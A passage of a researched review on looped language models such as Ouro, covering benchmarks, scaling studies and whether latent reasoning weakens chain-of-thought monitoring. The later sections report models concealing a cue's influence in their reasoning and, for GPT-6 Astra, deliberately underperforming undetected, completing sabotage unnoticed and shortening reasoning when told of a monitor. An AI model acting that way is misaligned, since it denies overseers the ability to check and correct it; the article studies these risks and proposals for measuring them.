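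|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.35 | 66.54 | 67.46 |
| BBH | 71.02 | 61.36 | 71.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.92 | 57.34 | 60.41 |
| GSM8K | 78.92 | 60.80 | 79.38 |

The published scores are therefore reproducible, at least on these four tests. The second user counted a GSM8K answer as correct if a flexible search of the text extracted the right number, while Zhu and colleagues list a stricter match.

That difference may also matter in another thread, *Lower evaluation results*, where a user got about 50% for the 1.4B model on 50 GSM8K problems. The respondent mainly attributes this to the small sample, but a model with 79% accuracy would very rarely score 50% on 50 problems by chance. The respondent also recommends flexible extraction and reports reproducing all the published results on the full dataset. Software faults could also cause low scores. The discussion list on Hugging Face's *Ouro-1.4B*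 page includes reports of a KV-cache bug and of wrong outputs when the model handles several prompts at once.

### Looped and ordinary models on the same data

A controlled test trains looped and ordinary models on the same data. The ordinary model is either a same-parameter or a same-compute baseline. A same-parameter baseline has as many parameters as the looped model but runs its layers only once. A same-compute baseline runs as many layers per token as the looped model, but each layer has its own parameters, so it has several times as many in total. *SMELT* (2026), a study of how looped models scale, points out that most papers use only same-parameter baselines. Their results therefore don't separate any advantage of the looped design from the benefit of extra computation.

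For a harder test of looping, reported in an appendix, Zhu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.36 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens. Some looped their layers two, four or eight times, while others had two, four or eight times as many separate layers. The models with separate layers had a higher average score across six benchmarks in every comparison. At four loops, the gap fell from 3.9 points for the smallest models in their table to 2.5 for the largest. Twenty billion tokens is less than 0.3% of Ouro's training, so these runs provide little evidence of how the gap changes with long training.

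They also fitted a formula to the training loss of the looped models:

L = E + A/(N + t₁)^α + B/(D + t₂)^β + C/(T + t₃)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the maximum number of loops. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula accounts for 96% of the variation in the losses used to fit it. But it has a separate term for loops, so it assumes that an extra loop lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. It therefore cannot show whether looping helps more as models grow.

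The best test of Ouro's loop comes from Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They trained a model with 730 million parameters that runs 28 layers four times, as Ouro does, on 336 billion tokens. Its baselines had 28 separate layers, with the same parameter count, and 112 separate layers, with 2.9 billion parameters and about the same arithmetic per token. The share of the gap that looping recovers is

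(looped score − 28-layer score) / (112-layer score − 28-layer score)

| Test | 28 layers | 28 layers × 4 loops | 112 layers | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 74% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.9 | 54% |
| BBH | 34.4 | 45.8 | 55.9 | 53% |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 54.9 | 43% |
| HumanEval+ | 21.3 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 41% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 38.8 | 24% |
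| MATH-500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 47.6 | 23% |

The looped model scores higher than the same-parameter baseline and lower than the same-compute baseline on all ten tests in the study, seven of which appear here. It closes most of the gap between the two baselines on grade-school arithmetic, but only a quarter of it on quiz questions, which depend on stored facts. MATH-500 is an exception, since it requires reasoning but the looped model closes the smallest share of the gap there.

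The way Ouro loops may explain the exception. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that runs eight layers once, loops the next twelve eight times, and runs eight more once. It stores 28 layers and applies 112, like the Ouro-style model, but scored 32.8 on MATH-500, closing 57% of the gap. The complete Huginn design, which also feeds the processed input back in at every loop and starts from a random state, beat the Ouro design on all ten tests. Most of its advantage came from the middle loop and the repeated input, while the random start did not consistently help.

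Huang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the feed-forward networks in a layer. The looped models had 8 billion parameters, and the baseline, which used the same compute, had 32 billion. After training on 500 billion tokens, the Ouro-style model scored close to the baseline on GSM8K (78.9 against 80.8) but further below it on TriviaQA (51.0 against 59.0). The Huginn-style model beat the baseline on GSM8K, with 83.6. So a looped model can match one with four times its parameters on some tests, but it still does worse on factual recall.

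These experiments did not repeat training with different random seeds, so differences of a point or two may be noise. They also used a simpler normalization than the released Ouro models, so they test Ouro's loop more than its full recipe.

### How much one loop is worth

Longer training may increase looped models' advantage over ordinary models with the same number of parameters. In *Closing the Loop*, after 419 billion training tokens, a model with 24 layers and three loops beat an ordinary 24-layer model by 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. After 839 billion tokens, it led by 5.5 points. It still trailed an ordinary model with 72 layers.

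In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis measured the remaining disadvantage. They compared models with one, two, four and eight loops and the same effective depth, so that each did about the same arithmetic per token. Their measure φ expresses the value of a loop in terms of separate parameters. It would be 1 if looping a block were as good as adding new layers, and they found 0.46. This figure is for their training method and for models that loop a middle block, so it may not hold exactly for Ouro. The scaling law in *Truncate or Not?* (2026) also limits how many parameters looping can be worth, however many loops a model runs.

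Looping looks better when memory is fixed. In *Parcae* (2026), Prairie, Novack and colleagues held parameter count and training compute constant and tested how to divide the compute between loops and data. The best results came from increasing loops and data together, so a developer whose model cannot grow should use part of a larger compute budget for more loops. If memory is plentiful, separate layers are a better use of the same compute, at least for average prediction loss.

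### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues explain these differences by distinguishing between storing knowledge and using it. To measure storage, they trained small models, with 1 to 40 million parameters, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer, which together contain about 47.6 bits of information. Each person appeared 1,000 times in the training data, and the researchers used the remaining prediction loss to calculate how many bits each model had learned. Models with one loop and with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could hold the details of about 420,000 people with either number of loops.

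If the rate of about 2 bits per parameter held for full-sized models, Ouro-1.4B could store about 2.8 billion bits and a 4B model about 8 billion. This difference is consistent with the small recovery on TriviaQA.

To test the use of knowledge, they had models work out arithmetic expressions modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The expression "+ × 5 6 4" stands for (5 × 6) + 4 and has the answer 11. The models had to give the answer at once, without writing any steps. Accuracy on the longest expressions was:

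| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers × 4 loops | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers × 2 loops | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 layers, once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

On this task, three looped layers beat twelve separate ones with a quarter of the layer parameters and the same amount of computation. The task suits looping very well because it requires repeating the same operation. Zhu and colleagues also report only the best of three runs, so their results don't show how often training failed.

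Their other test used three-link questions, one link longer than "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Each model trained on a fraction of the 800,000 possible questions about 500 invented people. A six-layer model needed fewer examples to learn the task when it looped, and looping it four times also worked better than using 24 separate layers. The researchers suspect that an ordinary model has to learn the same lookup separately at several depths, while a looped model learns it once and reuses it. But they caution that the 24-layer model did hardly better than a shallower one, possibly because they had not tuned it enough.

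Results on MMLU fit the explanation only in part. Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro's accuracy after one loop and after four in each of the exam's 57 subjects, and found the largest relative gains in mathematics and logic:

| MMLU subject | 1 loop | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 31.0 | 79.1 |
| Formal logic | 23.8 | 57.9 |
| High school government and politics | 39.4 | 79.8 |
| Abstract algebra | 27.0 | 36.0 |
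| Global facts | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| Moral scenarios | 24.4 | 26.3 |

Scores rose 40 points in government and politics, a subject that relies heavily on recall, and nine points in abstract algebra. Scores on moral scenarios stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the small gain there may only mean that the questions were too hard. A model trained for four loops may also need several of them just to retrieve a fact. The experiments with invented data are better evidence because the researchers controlled what each model had to know.

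### A theorem about finding routes

Zhu and colleagues also prove that looping can combine facts quickly. Imagine n items joined by one-way links, some stored in the model's parameters and others given in the prompt. The task is to decide whether a route leads from one item to another. Their construction keeps a table R with a 1 for every pair that it already knows to be connected, and each loop updates it:

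R ← R ∨ R² ∨ A

A contains the stored links, ∨ means "or", and R² joins any two known routes that meet. After one loop, the table includes every direct link. Each further loop doubles the length of the routes it covers, to two links, then four, then eight. If the longest of the shortest routes has D links, with D at least 1, then 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. A route of 1,000 links takes 11 loops, while a method that follows one link at a time needs about 1,000 steps.

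In the construction, every token can read every other token, while a token in Ouro reads only itself and earlier ones. The construction also uses an on-off threshold in place of normalization. For n items, each hidden state needs 2n entries, so Ouro's 2,048 would be enough for 1,024 items. Each loop takes on the order of n³ operations, so fewer steps do not necessarily mean less total work. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and Zhu and colleagues say that the theorem does not explain Ouro's benchmark results.

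### Combining tool calls

Combining facts is similar to calling several software tools to fulfil one request. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compares Ouro, Qwen3 and Llama models fine-tuned on the same examples. On requests that needed several independent calls to one tool, Ouro-2.6B scored 83.0% and Qwen3-4B scored 2.5%. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 87.5%, so the shared fine-tuning recipe probably failed for Qwen3.

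On NESTful, where later calls use the results of earlier ones, the fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B solved 37.1% of tasks, slightly more than the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B (34.5%). Ouro-1.4B solved 19.1%, well below the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B (29.2%). Both Ouro models did better with more loops.

Popescu and colleagues note that Ouro has no non-looped counterpart, so they also tested two ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. The looped version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.0% on requests for several calls to one tool, compared with 14.0% for the original. It also gained almost 14 points on requests for a single call, so the benefit was not limited to combining calls. For OLMo-2-1B, looping raised the score on several calls from 14.5% to 26.5% but lowered it on single calls from 59.2% to 55.0%, which fits the idea that loops help mainly with combining calls.

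## Reasoning in hidden states and in visible text

When Ouro combines facts inside its loops, it does part of its reasoning between written tokens. Researchers disagree about whether this latent reasoning makes a model easier or harder to check.

Zhu and colleagues expect looping to make a model's reasoning more faithful. They call a thinking process faithful if its steps are correct and the answer depends on them, so that changing a step would change the answer. They argue that written reasoning often fails this standard because it may justify an answer the model has already reached. In Ouro, the hidden states are the steps that actually produce the answer, and the output head can turn them into text after every loop. Because each loop had its own prediction loss in training, they consider this text a faithful reflection of what the model represents at that point.

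Researchers who use written reasoning as a safety check take the opposite view. A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of harmful behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reinforcement learning shapes the chain of thought only through its effect on the final answer, so a model may write down things that training would penalize in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak gave two reasons why monitoring works: transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to leave information out even when told to. Latent reasoning could undermine the first reason. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, co-wrote both the Ouro paper and the paper on monitorability.

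Both sides can be right, because they have different tasks in mind. When a model can answer a question at once, its written reasoning may not affect the answer. But for a long proof, the model needs working memory in the form of text, which a monitor can read. Ouro's Thinking versions also use written reasoning, along with hidden states, to reach an answer.

The snapshots are also limited because decoding a loop's output shows the model's current guess at the next token but not how the model arrived at it.

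### Do the loops change the answer?

Zhu and colleagues tested faithfulness on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Many pairs are ambiguous. For example, the dataset counts a question about how to prepare for India's Union Public Service Commission as the same as one about how to prepare for the civil service. They reasoned that if a thinking process only justified a decision the model had already made, the answer would stay the same throughout, even on ambiguous pairs.

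The Ouro researchers began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, and it predicted the model's eventual answer with a ROC AUC of 0.99. ROC AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "true" case above a random "false" one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that the written reasoning had almost no effect on Qwen's answers.

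In Ouro-1.4B, probes could predict a loop's answer from that loop's own layers, but not reliably from the end of the previous loop. On 1,000 question pairs, loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer 55.1% of the time, and loops 2 and 4 did so 36.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues see this disagreement as a sign that the process is faithful, because the model keeps updating its decision.

The changing answers show that later loops compute something that matters. But 36.1% agreement is strangely low for a yes-or-no task, since two coin flips would agree half the time. One possible reason is that the early loops favor one answer by default. If loop 2 answered "true" 80% of the time and loop 4 independently answered "true" 27% of the time, they would agree on about 36% of pairs.

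The figure also limits how accurate the two loops can be. If both always gave a valid answer, exactly one was right on each of the 639 pairs where they differed. Even if both were right on all the other 361, their average accuracy would be (639 + 2 × 361) / 2,000, or 68%. At least one loop therefore did poorly, and a poor early readout is a simpler explanation than a model reconsidering its answer.

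The comparison with Qwen is also uneven, because the probe tested whether thousands of written tokens changed Qwen's answer, but whether more layers changed Ouro's answer at a single token. The early layers of an ordinary model may also fail to predict its output because the computation is not yet complete. A closer comparison would test whether the written reasoning of Ouro's Thinking versions changes their answers.

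Zhu and colleagues say that they could not manipulate the latent reasoning, so they observed it instead. That leaves their definition of faithfulness untested, since it depends on what happens when a step changes. However, Kirin did alter hidden states in Ouro-RLTT, by pushing them in chosen directions and by branching from disturbed ones. A direct test could replace the state after loop 2 with the state from a different question pair and check whether the answer changes to match.

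After the fourth loop, consecutive loops gave the same answer for nearly all 1,000 pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest either that the model never learned to revise its answers beyond its trained depth, or that the answers converge. The second explanation would mean that answers can stabilise even at depths where accuracy on other tasks declines.

### Reading success and failure from the hidden states

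Kirin tested whether the hidden states can be used to predict early on that an answer will be wrong. The main test used 599 synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with a ROC AUC of 0.758. Using the model's confidence in its own tokens instead gave 0.515, barely better than guessing.

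The cutoff matters because Kirin's earlier versions of the test used everything before the line marked as the final answer. In an audit of 510 questions, 56% of the usable answers stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been detecting a stated answer instead of predicting one.

Even with the early cutoff, a probe might work by recognizing hard questions. On 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin paired a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, but with only 73 pairs, the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K and on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

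A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore also in the text, which weakens the argument that access to the hidden states is needed.

Kirin used a different task, ranking finished answers by quality, to test how the readability of hidden states changes with each loop. At layer 8, a probe picked the best answer 40% of the time after one loop, 56% after two and 63% after three, compared with 28% by chance. A probe trained on the last loop also worked nearly as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first loop itself, so the first loop seems to hold a weaker version of the same information, encoded in the same way. This supports part of what Zhu and colleagues claim, since a single probe can track the computation across loops. But similar probes worked on MiniCPM, an ordinary transformer, so readable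 hidden states are not unique to looped models.

Using the probe to discard the least promising 30% of completed answers raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. But none of Kirin's attempts to make the model write better answers worked, including giving more loops to questions that the probe marked as hard. Kirin therefore does not claim that Ouro itself uses the information the probe detects.

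### Loops and harmful requests

Zhu and colleagues also report that Ouro becomes safer with more loops. They tested it on HEx-PHI, which has 330 requests from 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share that received a 5. With four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave three harmful responses, a rate of 0.009, and so did Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave only one, a rate of 0.003. These numbers are too small to rank the models.

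Responses became less harmful as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though accuracy on other benchmarks falls past four. To find out why, the team compared the 1.4B model's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to". The two groups moved further apart with each loop, and most of the unsafe responses came from questions near the boundary between them. Extra loops may therefore help the model recognize a harmful request.

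A model that became less capable, or that refused more requests of all kinds, would also score better. HEx-PHI contains no harmless requests that could reveal this. The team also limited the base models to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for detailed harmful instructions. The test measures only how the model responds to users' requests, not whether a reader could tell if the model had a harmful aim of its own.

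Zhu and colleagues also propose decoding a draft from an early loop and screening it for safety, so that unsafe responses can be stopped before the user sees them. This relies on early predictions being similar to the final ones. Their Quora experiment suggests they may not be, since loop 2 agreed with loop 4 on barely a third of the pairs. Screening the output of the last loop would avoid this problem but require running all four loops.

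### Does looping make written reasoning less revealing?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested the worry about monitoring directly in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). They gave Ouro's Thinking versions questions from eight tasks, along with a cue that could affect the answer. In five tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition for the model to take into account. A second language model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned using the cue. In some runs, the researchers also told Ouro to conceal the cue's influence.

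The score accounts for the possibility that a model may not need the cue. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the cue are then due to the cue. If the monitor detects the cue's influence in 30% of all correct answers given with the cue, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. The maximum score is 100%.

With instructions to conceal, scores fell on three tasks as the researchers raised the number of loops from four to eight. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking:

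| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 loops | 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 7,693 | 8,033 |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Changes in length or accuracy do not explain the drop well. The answers did not get shorter, and Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in either measure across all tasks, both models and both sets of concealment instructions. In one logic puzzle, the model's reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, though the model reached the same answer each time.

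The logic task had only 50 questions, and the score used only those where the cue helped at all three depths tested (four, six and eight loops), so the size of its drop is uncertain. The result is also hard to interpret because six and eight loops are beyond Ouro's trained depth. The 1.4B model's average accuracy under concealment hardly changed, from 66.7% to 67.2%. If the extra loops had replaced written reasoning with better hidden reasoning, one might expect a larger gain. Perhaps the model simply became better at following the instruction to conceal. A comparison with two loops would have helped, but at that depth the model repeated itself too much to test.

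Wang and colleagues also compared six ordinary models with Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice. Under instructions to conceal, the looped model averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without those instructions, it scored 81.4%, higher than all six. The models differ in data and training, and two loops is a mild case, but the result shows that looping does not have to make a model hard to monitor. They also cite a less favourable result from September 2026. Kuhn, Westover and a co-author found that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

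### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These questions reached a much wider audience in September 2026. On 1 September, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model would make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* that the technique was "recurrent depth", another name for looping.

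OpenAI has said little publicly about Astra's architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement, quoted in full in the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, neither confirms nor denies looping. Kahn reports that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra does loop. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention looping. In October, Wang and colleagues still called Astra's looping speculation. Claims about the number of loops are guesses, including the estimate of three or four in the post on Astra's architecture.

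OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Simply telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage of the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

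Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pre-training has made them much more capable without written reasoning. Pachocki does not mention looping, but it could contribute to the third cause because it adds computation before each token.

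The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame. According to the introduction to a Chinese translation of his article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), stronger models make fewer mistakes and so need less space to correct them. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning does not explain all of the drop in monitorability.

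Much of the alarm was about what might come next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Ouro's Thinking versions produce readable text besides the final answer, contrary to Kahn's description of looped models.

Effective depth is a better guide to the risk than looping itself. According to the post on Astra's architecture, 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Ouro-1.4B has an effective depth of 96 layers, the same as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, so Ouro is unremarkable by this measure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that the number of loops could be set low now and easily raised later. Ouro gets worse beyond four loops, but Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of loops, can use 64. The danger therefore depends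 on how a developer trains the model, which outsiders cannot tell from the number of loops it currently uses.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wants companies to publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. It proposes measuring opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that can occur without passing through readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that developers can calculate this from a model's design before training begins. The measure would complement monitorability tests because it captures how much hidden reasoning a model can do, not how the model uses that capacity.

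### ByteDance's next step

ByteDance Seed has since moved to a design that gives hidden reasoning more room, described in *Recycler* (25 October 2026). The model passes each token's hidden state through a small adapter and feeds the result into the computation for the next token, together with that token's usual input vector. Unlike Coconut, which replaces written steps with hidden states, Recycler keeps the written tokens and adds a hidden channel beside them.

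ByteDance reports that Recycler outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters, with the clearest gains in reasoning and mathematics, and adds negligible overhead during generation. It works best when developers build it in early, though they can also add it late in training.

Recycler is a bigger change for monitoring than Ouro's loops. Ouro's looping ends with each token, and later tokens can use the results only through the text and the KV cache, as in an ordinary transformer. In Recycler, a chain of hidden computation can continue from token to token for the full length of the answer.
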